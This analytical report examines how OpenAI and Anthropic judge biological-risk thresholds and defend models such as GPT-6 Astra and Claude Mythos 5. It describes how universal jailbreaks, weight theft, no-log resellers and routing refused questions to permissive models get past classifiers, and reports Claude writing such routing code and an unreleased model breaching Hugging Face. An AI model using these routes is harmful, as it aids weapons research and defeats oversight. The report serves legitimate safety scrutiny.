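Astra reached none of the four thresholds for Critical, and OpenAI gave that as its reason for not treating the model as Critical. However, the thresholds were provisional, and the tests covered only part of the definition.

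Some evidence in the same system card points the other way. SecureBio asked AI agents to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, and the helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could generate usable protein designs within the task's limits. Neither result shows that Astra could help an expert create a new weapon. But if OpenAI had asked whether it could rule out Critical, as it had with High, it would have needed to explain why these results didn't change the answer.

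### Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic had faced a closer decision in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5. The company found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model had crossed CB-1, the threshold for known weapons. It treated the model as having crossed that threshold because the model gave specific, actionable information that could save even experts substantial time.

Anthropic also explained why it might not investigate such questions much further. Once the necessary protections are in place, whether a model has crossed the threshold becomes "less load-bearing" for its assessment of risk. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but the precaution can then last indefinitely without anyone finding out whether it was necessary. More than a year after Opus 4, when its models were much stronger, Anthropic still described the question as hard to answer.

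CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, was harder to judge. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet give uplift to well-resourced actors trying to produce novel weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 hadn't crossed the threshold either, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It considered the model too weak at coming up with ideas and recovering from serious errors to replace most kinds of world-class expert. But it thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially improve its chances of success, and might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

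The finding depends heavily on the wording of CB-2, which Anthropic had changed in May. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 suggests that the model would have met the earlier test, used for Opus 4.6, of whether it could give uplift to well-resourced actors. Under the new wording, the model had to replace a scarce specialist, and Anthropic could reasonably say that it didn't. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it. But the company's view of its models had changed much more in four months than the two verdicts alone show.

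Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about the next model in the series, Mythos 5.1. In the system card, Anthropic cites the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment, poor technical calibration, and mistakes that only someone with significant expertise would catch. Biology experts who tried to misuse the model gave its help a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert, and no expert has given that score to any model Anthropic has tested.

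Another exercise with Mythos 5.1 gave less reassuring results. Five biologists with PhDs, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two teams that included specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists'. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought it would have been impossible without the model.

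Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely made up for their lack of expertise. The result still falls short of CB-2, because an ordinary specialist in plant disease isn't one of a few hundred world-leading experts, and writing a plan isn't the same as building and deploying a weapon. With only five teams, the comparison is also very rough. *Review of the CB risk determination* reached the same conclusion as Anthropic but objects that the finding depends too much on the subjective judgments of a few experts.

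### Why the burden of proof differs

Anthropic was uncertain about Mythos 5 at both thresholds, yet it treated the model as having crossed CB-1 and not CB-2. OpenAI was similarly cautious about Astra at High but not at Critical. Part of the reason is probably that caution required less new work at the lower thresholds. Both companies already had safeguards for known weapons, so they had little to add when they treated one more model as dangerous. They had much less in place at the higher thresholds. In February 2026, the only measure Anthropic listed against novel weapons was continued monitoring of its models' capabilities. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

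The earlier example can include these costs. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause 100 units of harm, and that safeguards would prevent all of it. It makes sense to use them when:

chance of danger > cost of safeguards ÷ harm prevented

If the safeguards already exist and cost 2 units to use, the company should use them whenever the chance of danger is above 2%. If it would have to develop them and delay the release, at a cost of 20 units, the chance would have to be above 20%. The 8% chance left after a clear test result justifies using existing safeguards but not developing new ones. Companies could therefore respond differently to the same evidence without being dishonest or careless.

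However, this argument leaves out the greater harm that novel weapons could do. If the possible harm were 1,000 units instead of 100, even the expensive safeguards would be worthwhile at any chance above 2%. The cost of new safeguards therefore can't by itself justify demanding stronger evidence at the higher threshold. The company also has a conflict of interest, because it pays for a delay, while the public would suffer most of the harm from an attack. A company that considered only its own costs would wait too long to add safeguards.

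*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post about the Mythos 5 decision, gives a different reason to expect too many findings of "not crossed". To conclude that a model has crossed CB-2, a company needs evidence that the model can help with nearly the whole process of developing a weapon, but one missing or uncertain step is enough to conclude that it hasn't. Nobody can ethically test the whole process, so there will almost always be such a step. The post argues that this creates a "downward bias" even when everyone acts in good faith.

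OpenAI's decision about cyberattacks supports this argument. In August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and in September it concluded that the model had. This finding required stricter security and monitoring even inside the company, and OpenAI paused work that didn't comply. Such burdens alone don't prevent a company from declaring that a model has crossed its highest threshold. But researchers can safely let a model attack real software in a closed environment, and Astra found and used previously unknown flaws during the tests. There is no comparable way to test whether a model can make a new pathogen.

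The developers have reasonable grounds for not declaring a threshold crossed every time they are unsure. CB-2 describes a specific ability, and Anthropic can point to specific weaknesses that Mythos 5 and 5.1 still have. If it declared that every doubtful model had crossed the threshold, people would learn little from the label about what a model could do. Extra restrictions also hinder legitimate biologists, who need many of the same capabilities as an attacker. Even the post that describes the bias accepts that companies shouldn't declare a threshold crossed on weak evidence.

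Despite its finding, Anthropic restricted advanced biological research in Claude Fable 5, the version of the model it released to the public, and kept similar restrictions for the next generation. Mowshowitz expects companies in general to add protections to an obviously risky model even if it is technically below a threshold, and to find a way around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He thinks the companies' recent release decisions were good, but he would still like them to honour their thresholds when doing so seems unnecessary, because that is the purpose of a commitment.

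The weakness of relying on such decisions is that the company chooses which protections to add. With Mythos 5, Anthropic added filters but kept its existing security controls, though it acknowledged that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a "significant chance" of accessing the model's unrestricted biological abilities, for instance by stealing its files. Anthropic was still developing its defences and didn't think any such state was making this a priority.

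A company could make these judgments easier to examine by publishing its estimate of the probability that a model has crossed each threshold, and the probability at which it would act. The estimates would be rough, but "not crossed" could currently mean a 2% or a 40% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, and those call for very different responses.

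## What a crossed threshold requires

Once a developer treats a model as having crossed a threshold, it has to put the promised safeguards in place. OpenAI has also promised to stop developing a model that reaches its higher threshold until the company has worked out adequate protections. Anthropic made a similar promise but withdrew it in February 2026.

### Kinds of safeguard

The most familiar safeguard is training the model to refuse dangerous requests or give safe completions. OpenAI also lists removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it.

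Classifiers are separate AI systems that read the user's questions and the model's answers, and block the exchange if it looks dangerous. Someone who persuades the model to answer still has to get the answer past the classifier. Slower and more powerful classifiers can review conversations afterwards, when no user is waiting for a reply. Human investigators follow up the worst cases, and the company can ban the account or contact the police.

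Some scientists have good reasons to ask questions that a classifier would block. A developer can check who they are, where they work and how well their organisation protects its systems, and then lift some of the restrictions for them.

The last kind of safeguard protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's classifiers and account checks. OpenAI's controls for High models include encryption, strict limits on which employees have access, and a requirement that more than one person approve changes to critical systems. A company that publishes its weights gives up most of these protections. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, presumes that a model with published weights couldn't meet the standard Anthropic recommends to the industry for known weapons.

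For the general public, OpenAI relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to create friction. It worries less about a single answer slipping through, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. A simple calculation shows why this matters. If someone needed 30 separate answers and each had a 90% chance of getting through, the chance of getting all 30 at the first attempt would be:

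0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

But this assumes that each attempt to get an answer succeeds or fails independently. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on nearly every question in a subject. Someone who had one could expect to get most of the 30 answers. Universal jailbreaks are therefore the main concern in the most detailed public case for a set of biological safeguards.

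### How a company argues that its safeguards are enough

Under OpenAI's framework, staff list the plausible ways someone could use the model to cause severe harm, match each one to a safeguard, choose a way to measure the safeguard, and set the result it has to achieve. A Safeguards Report then describes the remaining risk and the limits of the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group can accept the report, ask for more testing, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more restricted release. OpenAI used to repeat its capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place instead. It now calls that approach flawed, presumably because a model that refuses an exam question may still answer a persistent user.

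Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) applies much the same method to the protections Anthropic activated for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's policy required the company to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. The company didn't think anyone could reliably quantify this, so it interpreted the standard as a duty to identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in their way. It acknowledged that a stricter reader might demand protection against every route, or safeguards that never fail.

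Anthropic's case depends on the assumption that an attacker with basic scientific training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The company reached this conclusion after consulting outside experts, then listed seven ways an attacker could get help for that long.

| Route to sustained help | Main obstacles | Anthropic's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak that anyone can find online | Classifiers, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, quick repairs | The most important route, with the risk greatly reduced |
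| A universal jailbreak that the attacker discovers alone | The same, since other people would probably find and report it | Unlikely |
| A universal jailbreak bought or shared in private | The same, plus monitoring of black markets | Unlikely |
| Abuse of a vetted user's access | Vetting, monitoring, security rules for vetted users | Unlikely |
| Theft of the weights by the attacker | Security controls | Very hard for most attackers |
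| Theft of the weights by someone who then spreads the model | Security controls, action to shut the copy down | Unlikely |
| Questions that look harmless but add up to help | Classifiers trained to catch them | Unlikely |

The best evidence concerns the first row. In a public challenge, Anthropic invited people to defeat an earlier set of classifiers and get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. They took 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's.

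Successful jailbreaks also seemed to make the answers worse. Across the eight questions, the answers that passed averaged about 4.8 points for detail, compared with 7.0 for a helpful-only model. Anthropic describes the helpful-only scores as "consistently much higher", but on one question the jailbroken answers scored higher, 4.8 to 4.4. Anthropic points out that participants moved on as soon as they passed, so they may have been able to get more detail.

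None of this testing used the system that Anthropic released. Anthropic warned that the production classifiers might be easier to defeat because they were smaller and set to block fewer harmless questions. In automated tests, the released system blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised versions of harmful biology questions. Those tests used known techniques, and a determined attacker would look for new ones.

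Anthropic therefore planned for some jailbreaks to succeed. It offered up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, or $520 an hour for a skilled person who needs 50 hours. In its tests of how fast it could respond, training a classifier on variations of reported attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. The new classifier took under an hour to build but could take days to deploy.

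Anthropic expected some risk to remain, with an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak available on at most one day in every five to ten. Over a 60-day project, that could mean up to six to twelve days of access. The attacker would keep losing access and probably get worse answers, but this still allows for much more misuse than the word "robust" suggests. Anthropic shows no calculation behind the estimate, but it is useful because later experience could prove it wrong, which is not true of the "unlikely" verdicts on most of the other routes.

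Anthropic admits that the case is weaker if its assumption about the attacker is wrong. Someone might get a useful plan quickly and then carry it out without the model. Anthropic said it couldn't be confident about how likely that was and left such threats out of its main analysis. Readers can't examine the assumption closely because Anthropic keeps the details of its threat models internal.

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra describes three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, that OpenAI used to test its safeguards at every stage of making a weapon. OpenAI keeps the scenarios secret but showed them to selected outsiders. AI systems now do much of the attacking in its tests, and half of the fixed test prompts came from an attacking system that OpenAI hadn't used in training Astra.

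Another of OpenAI's tests allows repeated attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is much harder than passing on a single question, because a model that fails 1% of the time has only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 independent attempts without a failure (0.99¹⁰⁰). Astra did better than earlier models. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers, so they measure only the model's own resistance. The full argument is in an internal report, which the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leaders used when they judged the safeguards sufficient.

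### The cost to biologists

Anthropic's tests of its classifiers also show how much ordinary biology they can block. The release version blocked 72.3% of the items in the Virology Capabilities Test and 64.6% of those in WMDP. Anthropic reports these results as evidence of good coverage, but the virology test leaves out some clearly hazardous information, and many of its questions resemble the troubleshooting that virologists do at work. A virologist without an exemption might therefore find the model useless for much of the job.

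Quick fixes to a classifier can make it block more harmless questions. When Anthropic retrained a classifier on new attacks, the share of harmless questions it wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of graduate-level biology questions. Anthropic thought it could probably lower this rate by adding more examples of harmless advanced biology to the training data.

Even a much more accurate filter would block mostly innocent people, because so few users are attackers. Suppose people ask a million biology questions a day and ten of them are dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would block about 10,000 harmless questions a day and about ten dangerous ones. A less strict filter would block fewer harmless questions but miss more of the dangerous ones.

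Developers ease this trade-off mainly by vetting users and giving those they approve more access. Anthropic exempts some users from its classifiers after checking them manually. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI promises stronger biological models to trusted government scientists, national laboratories, academic groups, companies and nonprofits. OpenAI monitors their use and can narrow or withdraw their access. It also forbids them to use the models for dangerous research that makes pathogens more harmful.

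These programmes suit large institutions with security staff and formal oversight. Small laboratories and independent researchers may find it harder to qualify, and those who don't qualify have only the restricted model. A blocked question might delay their work by two minutes or end a project. The published block rates don't measure this effect, because they come from test questions rather than from biologists at work.

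### The promise to halt at Critical

OpenAI's original December 2023 framework allowed the company to develop a model further only if its risk was "high" or below with safeguards in place. Version 2 replaced this limit with a promise to "halt further development" of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This rule covers biology, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI has had to apply it only once, to Astra's hacking ability in August and September 2026.

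An earlier accident makes the case harder to interpret. After another unreleased model broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI had begun to tighten its security before it had any finding about Astra. The main events were:

- After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models. The pause covered some of Astra's training.
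- On August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It paused internal work on the model that didn't yet meet its new security requirements.
- On August 18, OpenAI reported that many tasks remained paused and that its largest planned training run was on hold. Some of Astra's training and testing already met the new requirements.
- On August 28, it restarted the large training run.
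- On September 1, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concluded that Astra was Critical. The same announcement judged its safeguards good enough for release.
- On September 3, OpenAI released the model.

OpenAI slowed down and reported "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring a model added roughly 20% to the computation needed to run it. If the new monitoring system raised a serious alarm, staff were expected to stop the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. However, OpenAI never described a complete halt in Astra's development, and it linked the two-week pause in training to the Hugging Face breach rather than to the Critical threshold.

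Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the promise took effect. If it took effect on September 1, OpenAI had nothing left to halt, because it had already judged the safeguards sufficient. A stricter reader would say it took effect on August 7, since OpenAI says elsewhere that being unable to rule out a capability is enough reason to act. Even then, OpenAI could argue that it complied, because it listed new controls that day and paused the work that didn't meet them. The promise requires OpenAI only to have "specified" adequate safeguards, and the framework contains no Critical standard to compare them with.

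OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not meet that expectation. It was still rewriting the document when it released Astra. According to Axios, the company was rewriting it because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

### What the Astra case suggests for biology

The Astra case suggests that OpenAI would prepare safeguards while it was still unsure about a biological threat, and would make the formal finding only when it considered them ready. Preparing early would be better than waiting for certainty. But OpenAI would probably announce a finding of Critical and give an assurance that the model was safe to release at the same time, leaving outsiders no time to question either.

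Many of the safeguards that OpenAI built for Astra would be less useful against a biological threat. OpenAI isolated the model from the internet, limited what it could reach inside the company, and watched for unauthorised actions. These measures guard against the model itself attacking a computer system. In biology, the more immediate danger is that a person gets a useful answer and takes it to a laboratory, so protecting the weights and controlling who gets the answers would matter more.

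Defenders also have better options against cyberattacks than against biological attacks. When Astra found unknown software flaws, OpenAI reported them to the software's maintainers, who could then fix them. OpenAI also planned to expand access for defenders after a small group of testers tried the model's advanced abilities. Nobody can fix human vulnerability to a new pathogen as quickly as a software flaw. OpenAI's framework says that a new agent of the worst kind would leave society with "few available societal safeguards".

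OpenAI has begun to prepare for a model that reaches Critical in biology. It is developing four scenarios for that level. Its two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders helped it expand a list of safeguards it was considering. If a model reached Critical before OpenAI had turned that list into a specification, the promise to halt would constrain OpenAI more than it did for Astra.

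OpenAI has since proposed a broader rule for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that a company should have to document its safety argument before it continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI said the most rigorous form of this was a goal to work towards and that it was still writing the rules. By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage from research to public release.

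### When a rival does less

OpenAI's framework also allows it to lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it can lower its safeguards only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

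OpenAI reasons that a rival's release would raise the risk to everyone and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. This is plausible if anyone can download the rival's model. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, OpenAI's filters protect few people while still hindering honest biologists.

The argument is weaker if the other model is harder to obtain, less reliable, or good at different parts of the work. An attacker could also use both models and compare their answers. OpenAI decides whether the extra risk is meaningful, and it would gain from looser rules. The duty to stay more protective is meant to prevent a "race to the bottom", but it only requires OpenAI to be more protective than the rival in question. If every company adopted the same clause, one careless release could let all of them weaken their safeguards to just above the level of the least careful developer.

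It would also be hard to check how far OpenAI had lowered its standards. The framework sets no level of assurance, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out, so "more protective" has no fixed measure. More generally, a critic quoted in Fortune (2025) accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" but welcomed the updated framework. OpenAI didn't invoke the clause about rivals in its August and September announcements about Astra.

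### Anthropic's change from version 2.2 to version 3.0

Anthropic's older policy had a similar clause in a footnote. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second allowed it to do so if a competitor reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund conclude that this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional, including its promise to pause if it couldn't protect a model adequately. But many readers took that promise to be binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

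Version 3.0 dropped the promise in February 2026 and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic pauses, subject to the footnote | No promise to pause |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Anthropic requires them | Anthropic keeps them whatever its rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | Anthropic requires it at a higher level | Anthropic recommends it to the industry |
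| Effect of rivals | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if rivals do less | Anthropic adds stronger ones if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
| Future plans | Standards for later levels, many undefined | A public roadmap of goals that aren't binding |

For novel weapons, Anthropic recommended much more than it promised to do itself. It recommended that developers make a "strong argument" that their safeguards were adequate, which it expected to require security against theft by states. According to Mowshowitz, its own additional commitment at that threshold was to write policy recommendations about detecting particular threats early.

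Anthropic's main reason was that one company can't make the world safe by stopping alone. It argued that if Anthropic paused while less careful developers continued, they could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that the evidence about its models was too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, and that the US government had shown little interest in safety rules. Some protections it might eventually need were also more than any single company could provide. It cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

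Anthropic also thought the old policy gave it an incentive to find that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had could force a pause. Under the new policy, a Risk Report can conclude that the danger is unacceptably high without automatically blocking a release, so there is less reason to understate the danger. If a comparison with rivals' models plays a major part in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

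Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to view it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also note that the change didn't weaken any safeguard already in use, and that Anthropic promised to try to match a rival's better safeguards if the cost was similar. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would also send governments a strong warning, and they don't expect a worrying report to have the same effect. They fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

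Mowshowitz is much more critical. He argues that version 3.0 has no check that a model must pass before release, and that Anthropic judges the strength of its own argument. Because Anthropic can also rewrite the policy at any time, he concludes that outsiders have to trust the company. He thinks the old safety levels were useful because they forced Anthropic either to do something expensive or to admit that it hadn't.

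Anthropic's experience partly supports him. The company says that the old policy led it to develop better classifiers, and that the ASL-3 protections proved feasible at a reasonable cost. A firm requirement seems to have worked well when Anthropic knew roughly how to meet it. It would work less well if it called for security that nobody yet knows how to build, because the company would then have to stop indefinitely or change the rule.

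Mowshowitz thinks the most likely situation is one that version 3.0 doesn't clearly address, in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong competitor with weaker safeguards. He expects Anthropic would release the model if it considered its own safeguards sufficiently better.

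## How the safeguards have held up in use

Tests and trials can only predict how people will misuse a model. Once the model is in use, its developer can see what people ask for, but hardly anyone else can. In 2026, Anthropic published two accounts of what it had found. One describes scientists who used Claude for worrying biological research. The other discloses that Anthropic's biological classifiers had been off for a large group of users for eleven months.

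### Five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on September 10, 2026, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Much of it concerns hacking, propaganda and fraud, but five cases concern biology. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and most of the technical details.

| Research | Claude's help | Effect of the classifiers |
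|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Edited research documents and wrote code for the platform the scientists used | Blocked a grant application, which exposed the case |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped plan experiments and analyse data | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
| Studying how relatives of smallpox evade the immune system | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | None |
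| Designing new molecules based on animal venoms | Helped build a catalogue and design software | Very little |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the designs and progress reports | Very little |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with the grant application. The application described civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform disguised the scientists' locations and used a service that keeps no record of conversations. It also used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

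Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and alerted governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days. The scientists kept reaching Claude through services that stored no data, and Claude kept editing their research documents. Claude also wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models, because the developers had presented the code as a fix for excessive refusals. The project continued even though the classifier had blocked every request it was supposed to block.

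In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5. Both had lighter safeguards than Anthropic's stronger models. Anthropic considers neither capable of expert-level biological research and estimates that they gave mainly clerical help. Frameworks are meant to work roughly this way, with the strictest protections on the most capable models. But Anthropic's reassurance depends on its judgment of how much the weaker models could help an expert, and few trials with experts exist to check that judgment.

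The smallpox-related case involved a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5. The user was one of more than a dozen customers sharing a reseller's account. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan, and the classifiers allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Opus 5 also takes over when a classifier stops a biology request to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic chose it for this role because it can give a malicious user less help than Fable 5 can, though it could still draft a professional research plan in an hour.

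The classifiers are designed to keep novices from making known weapons, so they let most of the venom and toxin work through. Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases for using Claude from unsupported countries. A scientist doing the same work in a supported country might not have lost access. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to users it had vetted.

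### Why intent stayed unclear

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant to cause harm. Research into how bird flu adapts to mammals can help people recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but can also help someone make a dangerous strain. The venom project had an explicit medical goal, but its catalogue included starting points for paralysing agents as well as painkillers.

The scientists' secrecy is weaker evidence than it first appears, because anyone who uses Claude from an unsupported country has to hide their location, whatever they are working on. It is harder to explain why the toxin researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in official progress reports, but even that could be ordinary secrecy about state-funded research.

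Scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Even a classifier that interpreted such a researcher's conversations perfectly would detect no intention to build a weapon.

Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks who reviewed the threat report before its release, took a more alarming view. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* likewise described researchers using the models to develop such weapons.

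Anthropic interprets the cases more cautiously than Weber does. It thinks they show that scientists linked to "state actors of concern" routinely get around its restrictions to do research with possible military uses, but it writes that they are not evidence of imminent biological threats made possible by Claude. The published details support this reading better than Weber's. The chikungunya work comes closest to what Weber describes, because it aimed to make a virus more dangerous and was due to take place at a military institute, but Anthropic has published no evidence of a plan to use the result as a weapon.

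All five cases involve working scientists, some with state funding or access to specialised laboratories, whereas most frameworks focus on novices trying to make a known weapon. Novices may be absent only because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. But the cases do suggest that classifiers built to stop novices will miss much of the research that now worries the company.

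Anthropic wrote that it knew of no private company that had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its own platform for biological weapons. OpenAI and Google have publicised attempts to copy their models' abilities, but neither appears to have published a comparable set of biology cases.

### Eleven months without classifiers

The other disclosure concerned Anthropic's contractors. AI companies pay large numbers of people to talk to their models and rate the answers, and use the results to improve the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), based on Anthropic's August Risk Report, reports that Anthropic first released a model with the biological classifiers in May 2025, but that until April 2026 they didn't run on any traffic from the platforms the contractors used. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated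 around 133 million exchanges.

The cause was a software flag intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the usual reviewers never received the conversations. Most of the contractors could ask whatever they liked instead of rating a fixed set of answers.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors' checks couldn't have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors", people with only basic technical training. It also thought an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor as a red-teamer, someone paid to try to get harmful answers out of a model.

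In its 2025 case for these safeguards, Anthropic judged it unlikely that a vetted user's access would be abused, because of its vetting and monitoring. But the vetting of the contractors was often weak, and the usual monitoring was missing. Most of Anthropic's published testing measured how hard it was to get past the classifiers, so it doesn't apply when the classifiers aren't running.

To find out whether anyone had taken advantage of the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent. The results were:

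- The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.
- Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems.
- Another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises.
- That left 62, all of which staff read, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random.

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

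This is fairly good evidence against widespread, obvious misuse, but weaker evidence against a single careful attacker. According to Anthropic, red-teaming would have been good cover for an attacker, yet staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts. If none of the 30 was concerning, the true rate could still be as high as 10%, or nearly 40 transcripts, by the 3/*n* rule of thumb. Reading all 378 would have settled whether any of the flagged conversations was concerning.

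The length of the conversations is also only partly reassuring, because the contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, so someone could have spread a long series of questions over many short conversations. Reading flagged transcripts also can't show how many dangerous ones Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could estimate that by planting realistic harmful conversations in the data and counting how many the model flagged.

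The discovery led Anthropic to raise its published estimate of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low". Anthropic hadn't considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 Risk Report, which came out while the gap was still open. An independent blogger, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), called the revision a "quiet retroactive downgrade" affecting the category for known chemical and biological weapons.

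Anthropic also disclosed a second failure on the same platforms, which it learned about from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, with no biological blocking. Anthropic closed the route the day it received the tip, which concerned the stolen access and not the eleven months without classifiers.

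People outside Anthropic learned about the missing classifiers from the company, about four months after the gap had closed. Contractors could have noticed earlier only by asking questions that the classifiers should have blocked. Readers of the February report could not tell that its rating was based on incomplete information.

Anthropic wrote that the episode increased the likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz agrees that this is the main worry, and is troubled by how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect. If he heard that someone had defeated the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance the person had bypassed them rather than found a jailbreak. He also praises Anthropic for disclosing failures it could have kept quiet.

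Anthropic says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. When the Risk Report came out in August, The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A company that had the same problem but never looked for it, or never disclosed it, would seem safer to outsiders than Anthropic.

### Models that anyone can download

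All of this monitoring requires the developer, or a partner, to run the model on its own computers. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer never sees the questions. The user can leave out the classifiers and train the model further so that it refuses less often. The developer has no account to ban, and it can't recall or repair copies that people have downloaded.

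Some users already combine models they run themselves with models that a company monitors. In one case involving conventional weapons, Anthropic found a researcher in China who used Claude alongside a model on an internal network. Anthropic could see the work that passed through Claude and ban the account, but it had no control over the other model.

On services that store no conversations, a classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators can't look back for a pattern across many harmless-looking questions. That helps explain how the chikungunya scientists kept using Claude after Anthropic had identified their platform.

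Strong abilities can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic says it has found unauthorised distillation campaigns against Claude by seven Chinese AI companies since February 2026. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and over 23 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. The campaigns mainly targeted skills such as reasoning and programming. But Anthropic says its research shows that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological abilities even if few of the copied answers are about biology, while Claude's safeguards don't carry over.

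That is plausible, because general reasoning helps with biology as with most other subjects. But Anthropic doesn't give figures to support the biological claim, and it has a commercial interest in stopping its rivals from copying Claude. Someone would have to test a model before and after distillation to show how much biological ability it gained.

Developers who publish weights have more reason to test thoroughly before release, because they can't fix much afterwards. They also need to test what the model can do once someone has removed its refusals. At least one such developer, Reflection, has studied novices, in a small trial of Beam.

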